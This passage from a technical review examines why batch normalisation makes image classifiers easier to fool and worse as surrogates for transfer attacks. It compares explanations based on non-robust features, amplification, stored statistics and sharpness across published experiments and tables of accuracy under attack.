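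Benz and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget for their transfer tests, so their success rates are hard to compare with those in other papers. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM from a ResNet-50 with BN fooled Inception-v3 on 17.7% of images, about half the rate Benz and colleagues report. A larger budget in their tests could explain the difference. Their comparison between surrogates with and without BN should still hold if both used the same budget.

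### Matching the target's normalisation

The ImageNet results above suggest that a surrogate does not have to match its target's normalisation, although matching might help if networks with the same kind of normalisation learn similar features. ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 normally contain BN, yet adversarial examples made on surrogates without BN fooled them more often than those made on surrogates with it.

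The VGG experiment shows that matching the surrogate's use of BN to the target's helps, but not enough to make a surrogate with BN the better choice, even against a target with BN. Leaving BN out of the surrogate lowers the target's accuracy by 20.4 points when the target is VGG-13 without BN, but by only 2.1 points when it is VGG-13 with BN. The average, about 11 points, is the advantage of a surrogate without BN regardless of the target. Half the difference, about 9 points, is the effect of matching, which adds to that advantage when the target has no BN and subtracts from it when the target does. The same calculation gives about 11 and 7 points for VGG-16, and 11 and 6 for VGG-19.

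Minjing Dong and colleagues put more weight on whether the two networks use the same kind of normalisation. They tested attacks between CIFAR-10 networks with five kinds of normalisation. Most networks kept around 70% accuracy on adversarial images made using a network with a different kind, but around 50% when attacked directly. They attribute this gap mainly to the difference in normalisation. But transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, even between networks that differ only in their random seed. To isolate the effect of normalisation, they would also have needed to test attacks between separately trained networks with the same kind.

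In their results, a network with instance normalisation was a worse surrogate for one with layer normalisation than a network with BN was, leaving the target with 74.34% accuracy rather than 71.29%. This goes against a simple matching rule, under which instance normalisation should be a good surrogate because it and layer normalisation both use statistics from a single image. Instance normalisation seems to make a poor surrogate in general.

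Their defence provides a better-controlled test. Each normalisation position in the network holds both a BN layer and an instance normalisation layer, and the network uses one at random each time it runs. The attacker may therefore compute gradients through one combination of layers, and the network may then classify the image with another. All combinations share the same convolutional weights, so separate training cannot explain a failure to transfer between combinations.

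When the two combinations differed at 10 of the 20 positions, the network kept 61.09% accuracy on average, compared with 52.16% for an ordinary network with BN under direct attack. The choice of layers also mattered, as these results for 20-step PGD show. The single-layer rows come from ordinary networks with no random choice.

| Normalisation available to the network | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
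| Layer only | 45.44% |
| Group only | 45.66% |
| Group or layer | 46.67% |
| Batch only | 52.16% |
| Batch or layer | 55.67% |
| Batch or instance | 60.69% |

Choosing between group and layer normalisation barely helps, but choosing between batch and instance normalisation helps a lot. This fits the finding that gradients are less similar when one network uses stored averages and the other uses statistics from a single image.

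However, randomness can also make an attack fail by disrupting its search. The network that randomly switched between batch and instance normalisation kept 65.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than under PGD, although AutoAttack was the stronger attack on all the ordinary networks. Part of the apparent mismatch may therefore come from attacks that work poorly on a changing network.

A mismatch in normalisation may also matter less than the rest of the architecture, since Hwang and colleagues' grouping put the two ResNet-50s together despite their different normalisation.

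### Other differences between the surrogates

Removing BN can also change a network's accuracy, and lower accuracy might go with different features. In the ImageNet transfer tests, the ResNet-50 without BN is five points less accurate than the one with it. The two VGG19s differ by less than two points in accuracy but by 16 points in transfer under I-FGSM, so accuracy is unlikely to explain everything. Benz and colleagues did not report transfer from their networks with layer, instance or group normalisation. Those results would have been useful here, since the ResNet-50 with layer normalisation has nearly the same accuracy as the one without any normalisation.

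Training settings are harder to rule out. Both papers took their ImageNet VGGs from torchvision, so they do not provide independent evidence about VGGs on ImageNet. Galloway and colleagues note that torchvision's developers did not publish the training details, so the versions with and without BN may differ in other ways. Benz and colleagues trained the ImageNet ResNets themselves, using the settings from the original ResNet paper. Those settings were designed for networks with BN and may work less well for networks without it.

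On MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, Galloway and colleagues found that strong weight decay raised accuracy under attack from 53.2% to 87.9% without BN and from 8.6% to 66.2% with it. BN reduced robustness at both weight decay settings, but for the network with BN and weak weight decay, strengthening the weight decay improved robustness more than removing BN did.

The number of training epochs could also matter. Networks without BN often learn more slowly, so after the same number of epochs they may be at an earlier stage of training. Benz and colleagues found that attacks can transfer better from surrogates that are not fully trained. In some of their robustness tests, Galloway and colleagues trained small networks without BN for 40 epochs and those with BN for 10, to allow for the slower learning.

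These transfer experiments also used older networks. All the targets were convolutional, but standard targets now include vision transformers, which usually have layer normalisation. The effect could also differ for surrogates trained with newer recipes, such as the benchmark's ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues left modern normaliser-free networks to future work. These networks would make good surrogates for a new test because they match the accuracy of ResNets with BN but don't normalise activations.

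## Why batch normalisation might favour non-robust features

Training with batch normalisation (BN) usually makes a network easier to fool and a worse surrogate. Benz and colleagues suggest that both effects arise because BN shifts a network from robust features towards non-robust ones, which a small perturbation can reverse. Other researchers attribute the effects to the way BN amplifies small signals, or to the averages it stores during training.

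### The argument from accuracy

A classifier combines many features, so higher accuracy on clean images suggests that it uses more of the useful ones. BN raises clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack. Benz and colleagues infer that the added features are mostly non-robust, because mainly robust features should have raised accuracy under attack too.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for the correct class and classifies the image correctly if the total is positive. A robust feature contributes 1 whether or not someone attacks the image. A non-robust feature contributes 0.5 on the clean image and −1.5 after an attack. Learning the non-robust feature as well raises the clean total from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the total under attack from 1 to −0.5.

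The inference assumes that attacks work by reversing features. If some attacks instead exploit blind spots in one set of weights, BN could lower robustness by creating more blind spots. Accuracy under attack also depends on both the number of useful features and the share of them that are robust. Layer normalisation made ResNet-50 less robust on ImageNet but barely changed its clean accuracy, so a smaller share of its useful features would have to be robust, rather than the network having more of them. Benz and colleagues therefore wanted to measure that share separately.

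### Local input gradient similarity

Nobody can count a network's robust features directly. As a substitute, Benz and colleagues measure how much the loss gradient changes direction when they add a small random perturbation $\nu$ to the image. They call the average cosine similarity of the two gradients local input gradient similarity (LIGS):

$$\mathrm{LIGS} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x J(x,y) \cdot \nabla_x J(x+\nu,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x,y)\|\;\|\nabla_x J(x+\nu,y)\|}\right]$$

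If the gradient is (3, 1) at the image and (1, 3) at the perturbed copy, the similarity is 6/10, or 0.6. A value of 1 means the gradient keeps its direction. The standard choice of $\nu$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01.

For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, LIGS fell during standard training and was lower with BN than without it throughout. Uniform noise and perturbations from FGSM and PGD gave the same ordering. Instance, layer and group normalisation also lowered LIGS, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In a network trained on adversarial examples, LIGS stayed close to 1. When Benz and colleagues added a training loss term that rewarded high LIGS, accuracy under attack rose by a large margin and clean accuracy changed little.

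LIGS is evidence about local linearity, though, and a perfectly linear network can still depend on non-robust features. In two-class logistic regression with weights $w$, the loss gradient for a given label always points in the same direction, either along $w$ or against it, so LIGS is exactly 1. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to classify handwritten 3s and 7s, and a single gradient step on the input images raised its error to 99%.

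The measure can also fail in the other direction, because cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length. If the gradient changes from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001), the similarity is zero, although the loss is almost flat and a small perturbation can hardly change it. LIGS also doesn't measure whether a feature predicts the label, because Benz and colleagues designed it to be independent of usefulness. The lower LIGS of networks with BN therefore shows only that their loss surface bends more around each image. To connect this bending to non-robust features, Benz and colleagues needed experiments that controlled which features were available.

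### Training sets with only one kind of feature

Ilyas and colleagues had devised a way to separate the two kinds of feature, and Benz and colleagues followed it. To make an image for the robust set, they took an ordinary image $x$ and an unrelated image $x'$ from another class, and changed the second until an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the first:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|h(x) - h(x' + \delta)\|_2$$

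Here $h$ gives the activations of the network's last hidden layer. The search for $\delta$ took 1,000 steps and had no limit on the size of $\delta$. The new image, $x' + \delta$, gets the label of $x$. An adversarially trained network relies mainly on robust features, so the new image reproduces those features of $x$. With an ordinarily trained network, the same procedure reproduces both robust and non-robust features.

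The non-robust set consists of ordinary adversarial examples, each relabelled with its randomly chosen target class. For a third set, Benz and colleagues made the two kinds of feature conflict by taking images of one class from the robust set and perturbing them towards the neighbouring class in CIFAR-10's list. The table shows what images labelled "bird" would be like in each set.

| Training set | The image looks like | Its non-robust features indicate | Label |
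|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | A bird | Nothing reliable | Bird |
| Non-robust | Any class, at random | A bird | Bird |
| Conflicting | A cat | A bird | Bird |

On the robust set, the network's LIGS stayed above 0.9. On the non-robust set, a ResNet18 with BN remained near chance for about 25 epochs, then began to learn, and its LIGS dropped to a low value. This delay appeared with every random seed tested. Without BN, the network learned nothing from the non-robust set and finished at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes.

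An ordinary photograph of a cat can show which features a network trained on the conflicting set uses. The network classifies the photograph as "bird" if it relies on appearance, because cat-like images had that label in training, and as "cat" if it relies on non-robust features. With BN, the share of predictions based on appearance rose to about 80% in the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while the share based on non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. Without BN, the network relied on appearance throughout training.

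Benz and colleagues conclude that networks learn robust features first and non-robust features later, and that BN is crucial for the second stage. They also say that the network forgets most of the robust features it learned. The conflicting set cannot establish forgetting, because the network gives only one answer per image. As non-robust features gain influence, fewer of its answers can be based on appearance, even if it still detects everything it detected before. Testing the same network on images from the robust set would show whether it had lost the robust features or still detected them but gave more weight to the non-robust ones.

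### Preference or difficulty

A network may fail to learn a dataset because it is hard to train, rather than because it favours other features. Residual networks without normalisation are known to need carefully chosen starting weights, and the training schedule may have made the problem worse. On the non-robust set, Benz and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01 and divided it by ten at epochs 50 and 100, out of 150. Even the network with BN took 25 epochs to start learning, so a network that needed 60 would have reached the first reduction in learning rate before it had learned anything.

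The conflicting set provides a partial answer. There the network without BN trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.1, ten times higher, but it learned only the robust features. This could still be because it learns robust features faster than non-robust ones, since little loss remains to drive further learning once the robust features explain the labels.

BN may not be essential for learning non-robust features. Under ordinary training, Benz and colleagues' ResNet-50 without BN still lost most of its CIFAR-10 accuracy to their $L_2$ attack. If attacks succeed by reversing non-robust features, as they argue, this network must have learned many of them.

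The results are consistent with each other if non-robust features are hard to learn from scratch but easier to add to a network that already classifies images fairly well. Robust features can get training started on ordinary images, which contain both kinds, but not on the non-robust set. BN would then speed up the learning of non-robust features without being necessary for it. To test this, researchers could train a network without BN on ordinary images for a few epochs, then switch to the non-robust set. They could also try lower and higher learning rates, and starting weights designed for networks without normalisation.

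### Noise, fog and contrast

Benz and colleagues also looked for signs of robust and non-robust features in unattacked images. Earlier research had found that adversarial training makes networks more robust to random noise but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. Since adversarial training discards non-robust features, Benz and colleagues reasoned that noise mainly damages those features, while fog and contrast changes mainly damage robust ones. A network that depends on non-robust features should then do badly on noisy images and comparatively well on images with fog or altered contrast.

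Their VGG16s with normalisation showed this pattern compared with the one without. The pattern is also consistent with an explanation based on spatial frequency, because noise mostly affects fine detail, while fog and contrast affect broad variations in brightness.

The pattern is less consistent in other networks. In Galloway and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, BN improved a WideResNet's accuracy on images with altered contrast by 4.9 points but lowered VGG8's by 4.4. They suggest that BN makes networks rely more on texture, which noise destroys and contrast changes largely preserve. A faint texture is plausibly a non-robust feature, so this explanation is close to Benz and colleagues'.

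Instance normalisation gave the best results on contrast, which Benz and colleagues take as a sign that it depends least on robust features. A simpler explanation is that the first normalisation layer can remove most of a contrast change regardless of what the network has learned. For each channel, instance normalisation subtracts the image's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation. If a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6, halving the contrast around the mean gives 3, 4 and 5, and normalisation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This explanation does not undermine Benz and colleagues' other suggestion, that instance normalisation discards robust information about style such as colour, but they did not test it.

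### Other components and training settings

Many design choices might lower LIGS, in which case there would be little reason to single out BN. Benz and colleagues varied several of them:

- Wider networks had slightly higher LIGS, and deeper networks slightly lower.
- Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of negative values through, made no visible difference. SELU, a smoother activation function, raised LIGS slightly but lowered clean accuracy.
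- Strong weight decay and a high initial learning rate raised LIGS early in training and lowered it by the end.
- The optimisers SGD and Adagrad gave similar values, and Adam gave slightly higher ones.
- Removing the skip connections hardly affected a 20-layer ResNet. In a 56-layer ResNet it had a clear effect early in training, which almost disappeared later.

Only normalisation had a large and lasting effect. A network with BN and one with Fixup initialisation had nearly the same clean accuracy, but the BN network had lower LIGS. Higher accuracy therefore cannot explain the difference.

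The weight decay result also shows why LIGS should not replace direct tests of robustness. Strong weight decay made networks far more robust in Galloway and colleagues' MNIST experiments, but here it slightly lowered the final LIGS. These results do not contradict each other, because the datasets and strengths of weight decay differ.

### Amplifying small changes

BN could reduce robustness by amplifying small changes. If a channel's values normally vary by about 0.1 and the learned scale $\gamma$ is 1, the layer multiplies them by about 10, along with any perturbation that reaches the channel.

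Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), shows this happening in networks designed to resist it. The spectral norm of a linear layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. Researchers often clip the spectral norms of convolutional layers to 1 to try to keep perturbations from growing. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny clipped the convolutions of a small network more tightly, the spectral norm of the following BN layer rose. In a ResNet-18 with every convolution clipped to 1, some convolutions and their BN layers still had a combined spectral norm far above 1.

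The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, under 50-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| With BN, no clipping | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| With BN, only convolutions clipped | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| With BN, convolutions and each convolution–BN pair clipped | 94.6% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| With BN, convolutions and BN layers clipped separately | 90.6% | 26.0% | 41.5% |
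| Without BN, convolutions clipped | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

Limiting BN's amplification helped considerably against Carlini–Wagner but very little against PGD, while removing BN helped against both. Amplification may therefore be only part of the problem. The clipping was also incomplete, because the combined norms of the pairs were still moving towards 1. Some of the last row's improvement may have come from the clipping, which BN no longer undid, rather than from removing BN itself. Testing an unclipped network without BN would have shown how much each contributed.

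Amplification might also explain BN's effect on transfer. Suppose two networks have losses that change by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the input. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change each loss by at most $L\varepsilon$, and so widen the gap between them by at most $2L\varepsilon$. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny uses this bound to argue that smoother networks should share more adversarial examples. In ResNet-18s without BN, tighter clipping made each network more robust and increased transfer between them. However, the bound requires both networks to be smooth, so it may not explain why surrogates without BN also did better against ordinary targets with BN in Benz and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

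The amplification and non-robust-feature explanations may be compatible. A network has to amplify a faint pattern to use it, and BN does this from the first training step by giving weak channels the same variance as strong ones. This could be how BN helps a network learn from the non-robust set. One could test this conjecture by rescaling the starting weights of a network without BN so that every channel has the variance BN would have given it, and then training the network on the non-robust set. If the network learns, the initial amplification is enough.

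### Exploding gradients

Galloway and colleagues connect their results to a theory by Greg Yang and colleagues, who used mean-field analysis to study very wide networks with random weights. This analysis tracks the average behaviour of the neurons instead of each neuron separately. Yang and colleagues proved that stacking BN layers makes gradients grow exponentially with depth, whatever the activation function. A large gradient at the input means a small perturbation can change the loss a great deal.

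They also proved that BN gradually erases the differences between batches. Replacing one image in a batch changes the representation of all the others, and further BN layers enlarge the change. Galloway and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane and an untrained linear network. The classes had mixed by the 14th layer with BN but stayed apart at any depth without it.

Exploding gradients probably did not cause most of the vulnerability, because BN did not do more harm in deeper networks on CIFAR-10. BN lowered accuracy under PGD by 15 points in VGG8, 10 in VGG11 and 12 in VGG13. With BN, accuracy under PGD was between 28% and 30% in VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19. A single BN layer also removed much of the MNIST network's robustness, and one layer cannot cause gradient growth that depends on stacking many.

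Results for batch size are also mixed. The theory predicts that BN networks can be deeper when batches are larger, and Galloway and colleagues confirmed this with fully connected networks on MNIST. But at depths of up to about 25 layers, larger batches made these networks less robust. This is surprising if larger batches reduce gradient explosion, but the experiments also raised the learning rate in proportion to batch size, which may have affected the result. The theory also describes untrained networks, and training may change their gradients considerably.

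### Input dimension and weight decay

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicted that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of input values. Their analysis covered untrained networks, but their trained networks appeared to confirm the prediction. Galloway and colleagues argue that the trained networks fit the prediction partly because they used BN, and that the relationship is not inevitable.

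They enlarged MNIST images and trained a network with two hidden layers at each size, with strong weight decay only at the two larger sizes. These are the accuracies under an iterative attack with a budget of 0.1.

| Image width in pixels | Without BN | With BN | Without BN, strong weight decay | With BN, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | | |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
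| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Without strong weight decay, larger images made both networks less robust. With it, image size made almost no difference, but the network with BN was still about 22 points behind the one without. Input dimension therefore cannot explain the effect of BN. Strong weight decay also lowered the clean accuracy of the network with BN, from 98.3% to 93.3% at the largest image size.

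Some of the harm may come from how BN interacts with weight decay. Weight decay makes a network less sensitive by shrinking its weights. If a BN layer follows those weights, halving them also halves the standard deviation that BN divides by, so the output stays the same. Weight decay can therefore reduce sensitivity only in the layers that BN does not rescale. The original BN paper suggested that BN allows weaker regularisation, and networks trained on that advice lose some of the protection that weight decay gives to the remaining layers.

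### Stored averages that do not fit

Awais and colleagues attribute BN's vulnerability to the means and variances it stores during training, which come from clean images. An attack shifts the hidden activations, so the stored values no longer describe them. In a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the statistics of attacked batches differed from the stored ones, mostly in the same channels across batches.

These are the accuracies in their test, first with the stored statistics and then with those of the batch under test.

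| Data and network | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet20 | 99.2% → 99.1% | 7.7% → 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.1% → 87.2% | 23.1% → 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 93.6% → 89.1% | 29.1% → 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.6% → 91.4% | 53.7% → 57.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 62.7% → 63.5% | 4.4% → 19.0% |

Batch statistics help in every row, although VGG16 gains only four points. Awais and colleagues would also have needed results for the same networks trained without BN to show that the extra vulnerability disappears, as they claim.

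The interpretation also depends on how the attacker computed the perturbations. If the attack used stored statistics and the test used batch statistics, the perturbations were computed for a slightly different network from the one tested, and some would have failed for that reason alone. Attacking every image in a batch also helps the defence, since subtracting the batch mean removes whatever shift the images share. The defence would lose much of this benefit if the batch contained one attacked image among many clean ones.

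A network without BN does not correct shifted activations either, yet it is more robust. The mismatch can therefore explain the difference only if later layers trained with BN are unprepared for shifts because they have only received normalised inputs. It also cannot explain why layer and instance normalisation reduce robustness, since neither stores averages.

### Uniform margins

Theory gives another reason why BN might reduce robustness, at least in simple models. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, studied which solution gradient descent finds when many would classify the training data perfectly. For data centred on zero, their linear model with BN is

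$$f(x) = \gamma \cdot \frac{w \cdot x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i)^2}}$$

Without BN, gradient descent on a linear model approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. Cao and colleagues proved that with BN it approaches a uniform-margin classifier, which puts every training point at the same distance from the boundary. The proof assumes that such a classifier exists, that training uses all the data at every step, and that the starting weights and learning rate are small.

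In a simple example, class +1 has points at (1, 0) and (3, 1), and class −1 has points at (−1, 0) and (−3, −1). The maximum-margin classifier has weights (1, 0). The nearest points are at a distance of 1 from its boundary, so no shorter perturbation can change a prediction. The uniform-margin classifier must give all four points scores of equal size, which requires weights proportional to (1, −2). Every point is then only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, from the boundary. Both classifiers label the clean data perfectly, but fooling the second takes a perturbation less than half as long.

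The uniform margin cannot exceed the maximum margin, so in these linear models BN can only lower or preserve robustness on the training points under an $L_2$ budget. Cao and colleagues studied generalisation, and constructed two examples in which a related bias improves test accuracy. In both, a convolutional model with one filter gives the same margin to every patch of every image. The model might therefore have to draw as much evidence from a weakly informative patch as from a clear one, which resembles relying on non-robust features. It is unknown whether deep networks with activation functions behave this way.

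The theory also supports the concern that networks with and without BN may be at different stages of training after the same number of epochs. The model with BN approaches its final direction much faster than the model without it. Without BN, the distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps.

### The link to easier training

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced BN to reduce internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. Santurkar and colleagues later argued that BN helps instead by making the loss smoother as a function of the weights, so that gradients stay reliable over longer steps. Awais, Iqbal and Bae then defended the original explanation.

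A smoother loss in this sense is compatible with low LIGS, because Santurkar and colleagues vary the weights with the images fixed, whereas LIGS is measured by varying the images with the weights fixed.

Benz and colleagues think the reason BN helps training is closely related to the reason it favours non-robust features. Skip connections also stabilise training but hardly affect LIGS in the end, which suggests that more stable training does not explain the non-robust features. All four normalisation methods lower LIGS, yet on ResNet18 only BN made the gradients more stable. Benz and colleagues say the four methods all reduce covariate shift, which was the original explanation for why BN helps training. They think their evidence favours that explanation but does not settle the question.

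But all four methods also divide activations by a standard deviation, which amplifies weak signals and cancels changes in the overall size of the preceding weights. These effects could lower LIGS whether or not covariate shift matters.

### Training on adversarial images

In the ResNet18 that Benz and colleagues trained only on adversarial images, BN changed neither LIGS nor robustness. Their explanation is that such training removes the incentive to learn non-robust features. A feature that indicates the wrong class in every attacked training image cannot lower the loss, so it no longer matters that BN can help the network learn it faster.

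The disappearance of the effect under adversarial training does not favour non-robust features over the rival explanations, which also predict it. If BN amplifies perturbations, training on perturbed images penalises the amplification. If the stored averages are the problem, training on adversarial images makes them fit the images the network receives under attack.

Results from Haotao Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50s suggest that BN can still do harm when training mixes clean and adversarial images. Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille explain this with the two-domain hypothesis, which holds that clean and adversarial images produce hidden activations with different means and variances, as if they came from two datasets. A single BN layer stores one set of averages for both, which fits neither well. If a channel averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, an equal mixture gives a stored mean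 of 1, which is off by 1 for both.

The non-robust-feature explanation can account for the same harm, since training on the clean half of the data still rewards non-robust features. Separate BN layers for clean and adversarial images would help to distinguish the explanations. They would remove the mismatch but not the reward for non-robust features, so a large gain in robustness would support the two-domain hypothesis. Xie and colleagues used separate layers in this way and improved recognition of clean images, which shows that the two kinds of image benefit from different statistics. To explain the loss of robustness, the same experiment would need to measure accuracy under attack and include a network without normalisation.

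## Whether robust or non-robust features transfer

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features that different networks share. Benz and colleagues think that robust features transfer better, and that surrogates without batch normalisation (BN) do well because they rely on more of them. The two claims seem to imply opposite choices of surrogate for an attacker.

### Comparing targets and comparing surrogates

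Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by training five architectures on relabelled adversarial examples made with a ResNet-50. An architecture trained this way can do well on ordinary test images only if it has learned non-robust features that the ResNet-50 uses. The architectures that did best were also the ones whose normally trained versions were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

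This is a correlation across five architectures, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might both learn ResNet-50's features easily and share its other weaknesses. The experiment used only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so it can't show which surrogates are best.

Benz and colleagues compared surrogates instead. Other researchers had found that adversarially trained networks adapt better to new tasks, which suggested they might also make better surrogates. A preliminary test on ordinary targets supported this. Because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, Benz and colleagues proposed removing BN and stopping training early as less computationally demanding ways to get a surrogate with more robust features.

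Both claims can be true, because the features that make a target vulnerable need not be the ones that make a surrogate useful. Whether a feature is robust also depends on the perturbation budget. Suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.6, and an attacker can lower it by 0.2 for each unit of $L_2$ length. A perturbation of length 0.1 leaves the agreement at 0.58, so the feature is robust at that budget. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 pixel image by 16/255 gives a perturbation of length about 24, which could lower the agreement by 4.8 and reverse the feature. A network trained to resist very small perturbations can therefore rely on features that are robust at its training budget but non-robust at the attacker's.

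### Whole patterns and their parts

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* suggests how a robust surrogate could exploit non-robust features. It traces many of these features to small parts of familiar patterns. Robust features respond to the whole pattern, and the paper describes the two kinds as entangled. The alternative explanation is that non-robust features respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to the patterns people recognise.

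Suppose one ordinary network recognises dogs by the nose and the eyes, and another by the nose and the paws. An attack on the second network disturbs the nose and the paws, so the first can still use the eyes. A slightly robust network responds to the whole dog. An attack on it has to disturb many parts at once, probably including both the nose and the eyes, which the first network uses.

The researchers tested for entanglement by training a classifier on images in which only non-robust features predicted the label, then testing it on images in which only robust features did. If non-robust features were all unrelated artefacts, the classifier should have done no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, it reached 21% to 23% accuracy on test images made with robust networks, compared with 10% by chance. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it reached 24% to 31%, compared with 11% by chance.

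A few robust features might have leaked into the training images. To control for this, the researchers trained another classifier on images whose robust features pointed to the wrong class, so that any leak would lower its accuracy. This classifier still reached 22% to 24% on the ImageNet test, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. Both results support entanglement, although the CIFAR-10 result is close to chance.

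The researchers also argue that networks have more of their robust features in common. They made test images that reproduced the features of one ResNet-50 and showed them to a separate, ordinary ResNet-50. This second network classified 58.3% of the images correctly when the features came from an ordinary network, 79.9% when they came from one trained with an $L_2$ budget of 1/16, and 56.3% when they came from one trained with a budget of 1.

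These figures may understate how much two ordinary networks share. Each test image began as a random photograph, and images made with an ordinary network still look much like that photograph. The second network may have misclassified them because they looked like another class, even if it shared the features the researchers had added.

### Stopping training early

Benz and colleagues used a ResNet18 surrogate at different stages of its training to attack five networks. Transfer rose sharply in the first epochs and then gradually declined. They attribute the decline to networks learning robust features before non-robust ones.

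Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, found the same peak with ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, about one third or two thirds of the way through training. Transfer to two vision transformers, however, levelled off instead of falling.

They then tested the explanation by training surrogates on the robust and non-robust datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had released. If networks replace robust features with non-robust ones, attacks from the robust-set surrogate should get steadily worse after the early epochs, and those from the non-robust-set surrogate steadily better. Instead, attacks from both surrogates improved and then weakened together on all ten targets, peaking between about epochs 50 and 100.

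The reverse experiment used an ordinary surrogate and targets trained on four datasets, one robust and three non-robust. Attacks transferred best from the same stage of the surrogate's training for all four datasets. Gubri and colleagues conclude that networks from early in training are closer to both kinds of target, so favouring robust features is not how early stopping improves transfer.

The first experiment is less decisive for non-robust features than for robust ones. Gubri's team trained the non-robust surrogate on a dataset that Benz and colleagues describe as containing both kinds of feature, so the network could still learn robust features first. Gubri's team left out the two purer datasets because training on them was unstable. The surrogate trained on the robust dataset provides stronger evidence, because it had few non-robust features to learn and still became a worse surrogate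 late in training.

The reverse experiment did include the purer datasets. Entanglement could explain its result even if early networks rely on robust features, since disturbing a whole pattern would also disturb the small parts that non-robust targets use. But entanglement would not explain why the robust-set surrogate got worse.

### Sharp and flat minima

Gubri and colleagues attribute the peak to the learning rate. Their standard schedule divided it by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and transfer to each of the ten CIFAR-10 targets was highest between epochs 51 and 55. When they moved the cut to epoch 25, 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it, although the peak for epoch 25 was smaller. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking. The best time to stop training is therefore soon after a cut in the learning rate, which need not come early in training.

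They connect this to sharpness, which measures how much a small change to the weights can raise the training loss. If $L(w)$ is the loss at weights $w$, the sharpness within a distance $\rho$ is

$$\max_{\|u\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + u) - L(w)$$

Two measures of the loss's curvature fell abruptly when the learning rate dropped, just as transfer peaked. Curvature then rose slowly while transfer declined. In Gubri's account, the network first settles into a wide valley of the loss and then moves into a deeper, narrower region, where its features are too specific to help attack other networks.

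The timing alone cannot establish this, because cutting the learning rate changes many things at once. A stronger test is to reduce sharpness deliberately. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this in two steps:

$$u_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|_2}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla L(w_t + u_t)$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. The usual $\rho$ is 0.05, but 0.3 was best for transfer.

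The table gives average success rates against ten targets at a budget of 4/255, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Slight adversarial training uses very small perturbations, and weight averaging combines the weights from the last quarter of training.

| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Training cost, ImageNet / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.8% | 56.1% | 1 / 1 |
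| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% | 0.77 / 0.36 |
| Weight averaging | 20.8% | 60.3% | 1 / 1 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% | 4 / 8 |
| SAM with $\rho = 0.3$ | 48.8% | 85.5% | 2 / 2 |

Early stopping helps a lot on CIFAR-10 but adds only two points on ImageNet. SAM adds about 30 points on both.

Higher accuracy does not explain SAM's advantage. An ImageNet ResNet-18 trained with the larger $\rho$ was a better surrogate than an ordinarily trained one, although its accuracy was lower (67.9% compared with 69.8%). Strong regularisation does not always improve transfer, since raising weight decay above its usual value made it worse.

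Flatness and robust features could still be part of the same explanation. David Stutz and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend to have flatter minima. On ImageNet, slight adversarial training did about as well as SAM. A flat surrogate may transfer well because it relies on features that more networks share. Training SAM surrogates on the dataset in which robust and non-robust features indicate different classes would show whether SAM also changes which kind a network relies on.

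It is also unclear how flatness fits with the effect of BN. Santurkar and colleagues report that BN smooths the loss as a function of the weights, yet networks with BN are worse surrogates. Sharpness is hard to compare between networks with and without BN, because doubling the weights before a BN layer divides the curvature by four without changing the outputs.

### SAM and the Skip Gradient Method

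Gubri and colleagues also ran other transfer attacks on the SAM surrogate. The success rates are averages on ImageNet, again at 4/255. LGV collects several versions of the surrogate by training it further with a high learning rate, and DI randomly resizes the image.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 17.8% | 48.8% |
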